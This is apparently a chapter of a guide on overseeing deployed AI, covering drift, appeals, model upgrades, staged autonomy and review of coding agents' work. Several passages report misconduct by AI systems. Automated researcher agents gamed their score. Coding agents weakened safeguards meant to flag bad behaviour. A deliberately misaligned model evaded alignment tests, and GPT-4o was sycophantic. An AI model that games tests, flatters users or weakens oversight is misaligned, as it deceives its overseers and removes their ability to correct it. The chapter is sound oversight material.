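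The shop's stop button hands open conversations to staff, who can take over three at once but not sixty. The operations manager should find out how many the staff on shift can handle, and have the software tell the remaining customers when a person will reply. Staff should take urgent safety questions first. They also need a short summary of what each customer wants and what the agent has done and promised, with the full conversation attached in case the summary is wrong. A practice stop on a quiet morning would show whether this works.

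### Drift, complaints and appeals

Drift is a gradual or sudden change after launch that makes a system less suitable for its work, even if the system itself stays the same. The inputs may change, as when the courier rewrote its dates, or the right answer may change, as when the shop revises its returns policy.

Counting can reveal drift before anyone understands it. Suppose 84 of the shop's 2,100 weekly refund requests, or 4 per cent, normally arrive too late. That number would typically vary by about 9 by chance. If the date fault raises the share to 6 per cent, the weekly count becomes 126, far outside the usual range. The same change would raise the daily count from 12 to 18, which could easily happen by chance. The shop therefore needs a weekly count to catch small changes, as well as immediate flags for impossible dates.

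Users often notice faults that no count covers. OpenAI describes a method in which a reasoning model reads conversations for signs, including unintentional ones, that the user was not helped. At the shop, such signs might include a customer asking the same question three times or writing again the next day. Complaints are a biased sample, however, because a customer whom the shop wrongly refuses may complain, but one who receives €40 by mistake probably won't.

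In an appeal, a person reconsiders a particular decision, which can both reveal a mistake and correct it. Anthropic publishes figures on appeals by users whose accounts it has banned. The table combines its reports for both halves of 2025 with figures for the first half of 2026 from its *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Appeals | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
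| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that led to a ban being overturned more than tripled in the last half-year period. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, but the reviewers may also have become more lenient, or people with stronger cases may have appealed. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in that period, so the overturned bans equal about 0.4 per cent of the total. The true error rate could be much higher, because appeals equalled only about 3.5 per cent of bans. To estimate that rate, a team would have to review a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed.

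### When AI chooses what people see

People can't do this work without AI filtering. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Semafor compares the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels, and the investigators used AI to analyse them. Filtering has advantages besides speed. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups conversations into broad patterns, and notes that reading them individually is repetitive, can be distressing and exposes users' private information.

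People who rely on a filter risk learning only about the problems it detects. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check. A summary can also remove the detail that would have made a reviewer suspicious, and Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its summarising step.

The later steps lose cases too. If the monitor flags 80 per cent of the shop's faulty conversations, the sorting software keeps 90 per cent of those, and the operator recognises 60 per cent of those that remain, the shop catches 43 per cent overall. Perfect sorting would raise this only to 48 per cent, whereas an operator who recognised 90 per cent would raise it to 65 per cent. In a seeded-flaw test, the engineer can find the weakest step by recording which step loses each fault.

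The operator's daily random checks should include conversations that the monitor did not flag, to find faults nobody thought to plant. The operator should read these conversations in full, without a summary. If a fault affects one unflagged conversation in 1,000, checking five a day for a month has only a 14 per cent chance of including an affected one. For faults that rare, the shop depends mainly on complaints and on limits in the payment tool. The operator should also see a few of the flags that the sorting software dismissed, mixed in with the other flags and without the software's verdict.

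## Upgrading: keeping people in charge of change

In November, the supplier of the shop's model releases a new version, and the product owner has to decide whether to switch before the Christmas rush. Here, "upgrade" means any change to an application's model, prompt, data, tools or degree of autonomy, because even a small change to one of these can alter what customers and operators experience.

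| What changes | At the shop | A possible surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's new version replaces the old one | The agent rejects photographs it used to accept |
| Prompt | The engineer adds a line about gifts | Replies about ordinary orders change too |
| Data | Staff rewrite the help pages | The agent finds two conflicting answers |
| Tools | The order tool shows parcels separately | The agent counts one order as two |
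| Autonomy | The limit for unapproved refunds rises from €50 to €100 | The same mistakes cost more |

### When the supplier changes the model

The shop's software requests a model by name. If that name refers to the latest version, the supplier can replace the model overnight without any change to the shop's code or prompt. The new model may interpret the same prompt differently. For example, the old model may have accepted a slightly blurred picture as "a clear photograph", while the new one requests another. Suppliers change their models often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in less than a year.

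Krentsel and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in ordinary software. A program passes its tests and runs well, then fails when a driver update leaves it with less memory. They recommend stating important assumptions explicitly, monitoring them and tracking their versions. The shop's list might include the model version, the courier's date format and the size of photographs customers can send, each with an automatic check.

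### Why a better average can be worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year she has learned she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may now make wrong decisions about patients she used to judge correctly.

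They measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose the shop tries both versions on 1,000 saved refund requests, including many difficult ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

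Accuracy rises from 90 to 93 per cent, and compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6 per cent. The agent now fails on 40 cases that people had learned to trust it with.

Those 40 cases can outweigh the 70 improvements. Suppose the operators know which kinds of request the old version gets wrong, check all 100 of those requests and catch 60 per cent of the errors. With the old version, 40 errors reach customers. If the shop upgrades without telling the operators what has changed, they go on checking the same 100 requests, which now contain only 30 errors, and miss 12. Nobody checks the requests with the 40 new errors, so 52 errors reach customers. In this example, upgrading this way does harm whenever operators catch more than 43 per cent of the errors in the requests they check, and the harm grows as they catch more.

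Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect in a game where paid online workers judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept an AI assistant's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or get the correct answer another way and earn nothing. The assistant was right 80 per cent of the time, so players could make money only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85 per cent for some players. Players did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than players whose assistant never improved, until they had learned the new pattern.

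Either update would have helped a player who accepted every answer, so the players who lost were those who had learned the assistant's weak points. The game also kept players from judging the objects for themselves. The effect may be smaller in a real workplace if operators look at the photograph themselves.

Ordinary training does little to preserve compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained small models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. The second model performed better in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from only 40 to 76 per cent. Two versions of a current language model may well be closer than that, though a team can't know without measuring. The researchers also tried adding a penalty to training:

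total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old version got right

A moderate λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a high λ could reduce accuracy a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, and the results varied widely from user to user.

The shop can't retrain a rented model, but it can use the same idea to choose a prompt. Suppose one prompt produces 70 errors with the new model, 40 of them new, and another produces 75, 15 of them new. If each new error counts double, the totals are 110 and 90, so the shop would choose the second prompt.

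### Tools for controlling a change

With version pinning, the shop's software requests one exact version of the model, so a new release reaches customers only when the shop decides. This gives the shop time to test the release, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. The log should also record which version answered each request, in case the pin fails.

A regression suite is a set of saved cases the team reruns after every change to check whether anything got worse. The shop's 1,000 refund requests can serve as one, alongside the safety questions the agent must always pass to staff. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, the engineer should first run the old version twice. If the second run fails on 15 of the 900 cases the first run got right, perhaps 15 of the new version's 40 failures are also ordinary variation.

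Side-by-side review directs people to the outputs that changed. If the only decision in each case is whether to pay, the two versions disagree on exactly 110 of the 1,000 cases. The support worker can read those in 11 hours at six minutes each, compared with 100 hours for the whole set. The screen should show the two decisions in random order and hide which version made each. Suppose 28 of the 40 new failures involve gifts. The engineer can try to fix these in the prompt, and if that fails, the shop can warn the operators in one sentence, which is harder to do for failures with no visible pattern.

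In shadow running, the new version processes copies of live requests but can't send replies or pay refunds. The product owner decides to shadow-run the new version throughout December and switch in January, because the operators have no time to learn its weak points during the rush. Until the switch, the shop pays for two models and can't learn how customers would respond to the new version's replies.

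A gradual rollout gives the new version to a few customers first. At 5 per cent of customers, it would handle about 15 refunds a day. A fault that affects one refund in 200 has a 78 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300 refunds, which would take 20 days at 5 per cent but four days at 25 per cent. The shop should therefore decide when to expand the rollout by counting refunds rather than days. Each customer should stay on one version, because switching could give them different answers about the same purchase.

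To roll back to the previous version, the engineer has to restore the model, prompt and tools together, because a prompt rewritten for the new model may not suit the old one. Rolling back doesn't recover money the new version has paid out or cancel promises it has made.

Finally, a change record states who approved what, on which evidence. The shop's record for January might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
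|---|---|
| Change | New model version and one line in the prompt about gifts; same tools and limits |
| Evidence | The 110 changed decisions, 200 new gift orders, four weeks of shadow running |
| Objection | The support worker finds replies to angry customers "too eager to agree" |
| Response | The worker reads 50 more such conversations before the rollout begins |
| Approval | Release approver, 11 January |
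| Roll back if | The agent pays a refund already paid, or wrong refunds exceed 3 per cent |

The entry for objections matters because an approver can easily lose a vague worry among good test scores.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI overlooked such a concern in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company received several signals from people before and after the launch.

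| Signal | What it suggested | How OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|
| A trial with a small number of users | People liked the new version | It was the main reason for launching |
| Expert testers | The model's behaviour "felt" slightly off | The company launched anyway |
| Earlier internal discussions | Sycophancy was a known risk | The release process had no specific test for it |
| Feedback and early use after launch | The model was not behaving as intended | The company withdrew the update |

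The automated tests also generally looked good. In hands-on testing, some experts worried more about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI chose to go with the favourable results despite the experts' unease, which it later called "the wrong call".

The user trials were weaker evidence than they seemed, and a less independent check than the experts, because their measures included thumbs-up ratings and the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. If people reward agreeable replies, training on their ratings can produce a more agreeable model, and the same kind of ratings will then make that model look better. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

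Not every expert's unease should block a launch. OpenAI does not say how many testers felt uneasy, and people often dislike a change simply because it is unfamiliar. OpenAI would have done better to delay the launch for a few days, ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them, and build a test from those.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a slower rollout would have exposed far fewer people. But it might not have revealed the fault any sooner, because OpenAI had already tested the model on users in a small trial and measured the wrong thing.

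OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates. It also said that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and that combining them may have caused the problem.

### Changes approved in advance

If every small change needs a meeting, people will postpone useful repairs or stop reading the paperwork. One solution is to approve a plan for certain changes before anyone makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts such plans for medical devices and calls them "predetermined change control plans". Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

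A manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For instance, the maker of software that looks for skin cancer might plan to support new cameras, as long as the software detects at least as many cancers in their pictures as it does in pictures from the current ones. The maker would need a new application to use the software to diagnose a different disease.

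The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. A change made after a system goes on the market is a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, and the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). Such a change requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. A company other than the provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk.

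These duties start with the rest of the postponed high-risk rules. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. That spares organisations from having to reassess old systems immediately, but it gives them a reason to put off improvements.

The shop can write its own plan. Under it, the engineer may correct the wording of help-page answers without a meeting if every safety case passes and no refund decision changes on the 1,000 saved requests. The release approver decides on a new model, and the head of customer service decides on a higher payment limit.

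A plan like this needs protection against small changes adding up. If each of ten updates breaks a different 1 per cent of the original 900 correct cases, each will look harmless when compared with the previous version, but together they will have broken 90 cases. The engineer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that a person fully reviewed, as well as with the version just before it.

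### More autonomy is an upgrade too

Raising the shop's payment limit to €100 wouldn't change the model or prompt, but it would let more mistakes through before an operator sees them, so it needs evidence like any other upgrade. Chignell and colleagues compare an AI model to a new employee, whose manager allows them more independence if they have the right skill and experience. The comparison is limited because a new model version, unlike an employee who gains experience, starts without the old version's track record.

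Utah is testing a gradual increase in autonomy with real patients. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, however, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage covers about 500 further patients. He also says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

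Reviewing 100 patients' prescriptions can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error among 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, or 5 per cent if they recognise only 60 per cent of errors. Acne treatments also take weeks to work, so if 100 patients enrol in the first few days, the second stage could begin before anyone knows whether the first group improved. Nolla's weekly check-ins should eventually supply that evidence, so the move to lighter review should depend on elapsed time and outcomes as well as the number of patients.

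Two earlier Utah pilots, both for renewing existing prescriptions, used similar stages. In one of them, run by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. The standard rises as review loosens. This makes sense because a system that physicians would disagree with 3 per cent of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing the second.

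Agreement has the same weakness as an approval rate, so the programme should also plant some wrong recommendations to find out whether the physicians are checking.

The other pilot, run by Doctronic, has less definite standards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) calls for physicians to review renewals for 250 patients in advance and for 1,000 more afterwards, then 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. It lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Doctronic also plans to train the AI on clinical outcomes, and the draft does not require a changed version to return to the first stage. The version under monthly review may therefore differ from the one physicians reviewed more closely.

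In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately and objected that nobody had consulted the board. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The AI office's director told KSL that the state did involve board members in the acne pilot.

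### When review should tighten again

Fadul told KSL that oversight would become less rigorous after the second stage, but the report mentions no result that would make it stricter again. A sensible set of rules for a pilot like Nolla's might be:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious injury, or a prescription the AI should never have issued | Physicians approve every prescription until they find the cause |
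| Two or more wrong prescriptions in a weekly sample of 20 | Physicians review every prescription afterwards |
| Physicians miss most of the planted errors | The current stage starts again with better review |
| A new model, or new medicines on the list | The affected prescriptions return to the first stage |

The second rule balances false alarms against delay. If 1 per cent of prescriptions are wrong, chance alone would trigger the rule about once a year. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the rule would take about four weeks on average to respond, and at 10 per cent, less than two. A larger sample would detect the change sooner but take up more of physicians' time. The first rule has to be separate because nobody should wait for a second serious injury.

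The parties should agree on such rules before launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to Nolla's proposal, which contains the safety protocol. Unless the protocol already provides for a return to stricter review, the state would need the company's signature to add that provision. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the state can also end an agreement at any time, but officials may hesitate to close a whole pilot over two doubtful prescriptions.

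The shop can set the payment tool to lower the refund limit automatically. If the shop raises the limit to €100 and operators then find two undeserved refunds in a weekly sample of 20, the tool can return it to €50 that same day. Only the head of customer service can raise it again.

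## When AI agents do the development work

Until now, the shop's engineer has written the payment tool, its tests and every repair by hand. Suppose that in February the engineer gives this work to a coding agent, starting with making the payment tool faster. The agent rewrites 600 lines, adds 40 tests and reports that they all pass. The engineer skims the result for ten minutes and merges it into the shop's working code.

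The new tool can refund more than the €50 limit on an order. It adds up the earlier refunds and pays the new one if the total stays within the limit. If two €40 claims for the same order arrive in the same second, the tool counts no earlier refunds for either and pays both. The agent's tests send one claim at a time, so they all pass. Programmers call this a silent defect because it produces no error message. Another agent has now written the payment limit, which was the shop's best protection against the refund agent's mistakes.

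### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide what AI companies hand over to agents into three functions: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

| Function | In AI research and development | Who mostly holds it in late 2026 | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Writing code, preparing training data, running experiments | Agents | Rewriting the payment tool |
| Review | Checking the quality of work and watching agents for harmful behaviour | Agents, with people reading a small selection | Reading the 600 lines and the tests |
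| Decisions | Choosing research questions; authorising large training runs and releases | People | Choosing what to build and whether it goes live |

A company can decide separately whether to review an agent's code and whether to let the agent choose what to improve. The shop's engineer could read every line while letting the agent choose the next improvement, or choose every improvement without reading any of the code.

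OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote. But people may be giving up some of these choices. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of a project in which agents designed every experiment and "[d]irection-setting was the only meaningful role a human played".

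Agents are also improving at the small choices that make up much of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports on an internal test of Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. However, a choice that matches the researcher's can still be wrong, and a series of sensible steps can still lead to a question that didn't need answering.

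### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic has published two figures of about 90 per cent that are easy to confuse. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic as of November 2026. The other figure, from August, covers the company's AI research and development as a whole. Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90 per cent of that work, meaning that it did large pieces under close human direction. It "led" 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised, corrected and approved. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

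The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The rise since February is too large to be noise, but a model that overrates Claude's part would inflate the 26 per cent. Anthropic could check this by having staff rate a few hundred of the tasks.

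An average can also hide the cases that matter most for oversight. An average of 26 per cent could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of the tasks in every line of research, or that it leads every task in one line out of ten and 18 per cent of the tasks in each of the others. In the second case, there is already one line of research where people only supervise. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each kind of task and to identify any line of research that agents lead throughout.

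Outsiders have had limited success checking such figures. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

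EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's November 2026 estimates of how often its agents succeed without human help.

| Research task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
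| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increases can't be attributed to better agents alone. The gap between the last two rows is a good reason to set the amount of review by type of task. However, these rates don't distinguish agents that stop and report being stuck from those that hand over faulty work as finished. The shop would only have to restart a stuck agent, but it would pay two refunds of €40 for the faulty work, so it would need to count those defects separately.

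OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

Agents now produce more work than people can read. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in mid-August, and Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 by November. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show what their agents are doing and by monitoring whole chains of agents.

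### How 17 developers oversaw their agents

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly in their jobs. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), describes four kinds of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts work.

Some developers set limits in advance through the agent's settings and standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file that explained the project to the agent. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, perhaps because they relied mainly on prompts for individual tasks and seldom wrote standing instructions.

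In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach and divide the job into small parts that can each be tested separately. One developer learned to do this after leaving an agent alone on a project. The agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere. Developers also found it hard to judge how much detail to give an agent. One explained that if a developer describes a journey from X to Y with a stop at T, the agent may write that exact stop into the code when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop.

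Live monitoring was rare, and most participants never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. They also felt they had to reread all of it after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

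Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. Participants mostly gave agents small, quick jobs, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest is why they rarely watched the agents work. People who now leave agents running for hours may well watch them more closely. The interviews also can't show how many faults participants missed.

### Four shortcuts in review

The developers didn't have time to check everything, so they relied on four shortcuts. The right-hand column shows how each could have let the shop's double payment through, or caused a similar fault.

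| Shortcut | Why it is tempting | How it could fail at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | A plan is much shorter than the code | The plan promises to check the order's total, but the code doesn't handle two claims at once |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Results take seconds to read | The agent's tests share its assumption that claims arrive one at a time |
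| Skimming the output and the agent's summary | It reveals missing or unnecessary parts | A function named "check_order_limit" looks right |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground | The reviewer lacks the knowledge to object | The engineer doesn't know that the payment provider's software retries slow payments |

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since none of the developers could have read everything as carefully as code they had written themselves. But some shortcuts are easier for a team to make safer than others.

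Passing tests can be strong evidence if somebody other than the coding agent decides what to test. Before the agent starts, the support worker at the shop could list the cases that must work, including a customer who presses the button twice. The engineer can then use mutation testing to check how well the tests catch errors. This involves deliberately breaking the code in 50 small ways, such as deleting the limit check, and counting how many of the changes make a test fail. If only 30 do, passing every test proves much less than the engineer thought.

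Developers' trust in an agent's work is harder to correct when the work is unfamiliar to them. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they couldn't judge Go code. Reading more slowly wouldn't have helped much, but a colleague who knew the language could have checked the riskiest 50 lines in less time.

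Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. If each agent independently missed 20 per cent of defects, only 4 per cent would get past both. But if three-quarters of the defects each agent missed came from a shared misunderstanding, about 15 per cent would get past both, and the second agent would add little. Giving one agent the code and the other only the specification might make their mistakes less alike, but the shop would have to test that with planted defects.

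### Tools for understanding a change

Code reviewers usually work from a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds and removes, but they still have to work out what the program now does. For large changes, one of the developers asked the agent to trace the code and draw a diagram of how data moved through it. The diagram helped the developer see whether the main parts were present and connected correctly.

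A diagram of the payment tool would show the order database leading to the limit check and then to the payment. It would look correct because the fault is in the timing, which the diagram doesn't show. An agent that has misunderstood its own code may also draw what it meant to write. Ordinary software can avoid that mistake by producing the diagram directly from the code, but the diagram still wouldn't reveal the timing fault.

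The engineer would learn more from the side-by-side review that the shop uses for new model versions, and the support worker could read the list of changed payments without knowing any code. The comparison would reveal the double payment only if it sent the saved claims with their original timing, so that claims that arrived together were sent together again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues recommend adding the purpose of each change, the agent's reasoning and proposed tests to the diff, but they did not build or test such a display. A fair trial would have two groups review the same changes, some with silent defects, and show the extra information to only one group. It should measure how many defects each group catches and how confident its members are. A tool that raised confidence without raising the catch rate would make review less safe, because reviewers would stop looking sooner.

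Some teams reduce the number of separate reviews instead. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang, whose team built the advertising product in ChatGPT with coding agents and no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, ran the agents in isolated environments, and reviewed proposed changes in batches. Yang described engineers as managers of agents and advised other teams to adopt the approach gradually. He also acknowledged sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents. Batching interrupts reviewers less often and lets them see related changes together, but a large batch also makes skimming more tempting.

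### High scores from automated researchers

Agents that run experiments create a further problem, because they produce claims about the world as well as code. In 2026, Anthropic tested this with "automated alignment researchers", Claude agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's imperfect answers. The weaker model's position resembles that of people who may one day supervise systems more capable than themselves.

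The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 per cent if trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70 per cent using only the weak model's answers has recovered half of the gap. The Next Web reports that two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. The agents' best method recovered 97 per cent.

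Some runs gamed the task. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak model. On coding problems, another agent ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked. Both approaches could raise the score, but neither is evidence about learning from a weak supervisor. Someone would have to look at the method to notice this, because the score alone doesn't show how it was obtained.

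The best method didn't game the task in this way, but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training a production model. A single trial could have missed a small gain, but the 97 per cent in the experiment was still a poor predictor of the benefit elsewhere.

A team that lets agents run experiments should therefore take three steps before acting on a high score. Someone should read how the winning method works and ask whether it solves the intended problem. Software that the agents cannot access should score the method on new data. The team should then try it on a small part of the real application. Suppose a coding agent reports a prompt that halves the refund agent's wrong payments. If it does so by passing twice as many customers to staff, the operators will notice quickly, but the support worker could have noticed earlier by reading the prompt.

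### Should automated checks replace human review?

When agents write the code, human review can become the slowest step. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two to review. An agent that writes it in half an hour cuts the total from 10 hours to 2.5, a fourfold gain. Even an agent that wrote it instantly would bring only a fivefold gain, because the review would still take two hours. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. As agents improve, they could do more work in the time they spend waiting.

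One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed concluded that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the product's designers wanted. An agent could then rewrite the whole program whenever the requirements changed.

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read everything the agents wrote. A computer verified the proof, so nobody had to read it all. People still had to check that the proven statement was the one mathematicians had asked about, but that statement is short. A returns policy has no equally exact statement, as the shop discovered with the €50 limit.

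In the experiment with Claude Code's approval prompts, automated checks also caught far more dangerous commands than people did. So there is a case for relieving people of routine review even with imperfect checks, as long as the checks do better than tired reviewers.

Pistillo and colleagues are more concerned about agents that can't be trusted. An agent with unintended goals could weaken the tests or influence the training of the next model, which would then be harder to check. They cite Hacker-Opus, a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave and that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish from production models.

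They therefore want companies to publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise. The list could include starting an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, shutting down agents, and weakening the oversight of agents. Companies would also report every time an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions but, according to Pistillo and colleagues, has not said which.

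Both positions rest on premises that a company could test.

| Position | Premise | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks can relieve human review | The checks catch at least as many faults as people do | Plant faults in proposed changes and compare checks alone, people alone and both together |
| | The tests express what people want | Have domain experts write new cases after release and count the failures |
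| | The company can undo what the checks miss | Practise rollbacks and record what it could not recover |
| People must keep certain decisions | Agents may have harmful goals that tests don't reveal | Train a model to hide such a goal and see whether an independent team finds it |
| | Some decisions weaken later checks | Trace past incidents to the approvals that made them possible |
| | People judge these decisions independently | Plant flawed proposals among sound ones and count how many of each they reject |

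The last premise is the weakest part of the case for reserved decisions. If senior staff follow their agents as readily as people did in the trial with covertly biased agents, reserving decisions for them adds delay but little protection. Testing whether they do will be slow because reserved decisions are rare. If a company plants ten flawed proposals and its senior staff reject eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 49 to 94 per cent. In the meantime, the company could ask them to record their own view before seeing the agent's, as the shop's operators do for large refunds.

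The case for automated checks is weakest where the tests are supposed to express what people want. The automated researchers exploited gaps between the tests and what people wanted, and the shop's faulty payment tool passed through a similar gap without anyone intending it. This is a reason to put people's time into the tests and the specification rather than into reading every line.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because most code changes are not decisions that anyone reserves for people. Automated checks can handle a change that the team can undo and that doesn't alter the checks themselves. A change to the tests, the monitoring or an agent's permissions deserves a person's attention even if it is one line long, because every later check depends on it. This is already a practical concern. EconoTimes mentions an October 2026 incident report in which OpenAI said that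 two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

### What the shop keeps for people

The shop can apply the same distinction with ordinary access controls. Its coding agent can edit the help pages, the wording of replies and most of the code, and these changes merge automatically if the tests pass. The agent can read the payment limit, the monitor's settings and the support worker's test cases, but it can't change them. The release approver still decides whether a new version goes live.

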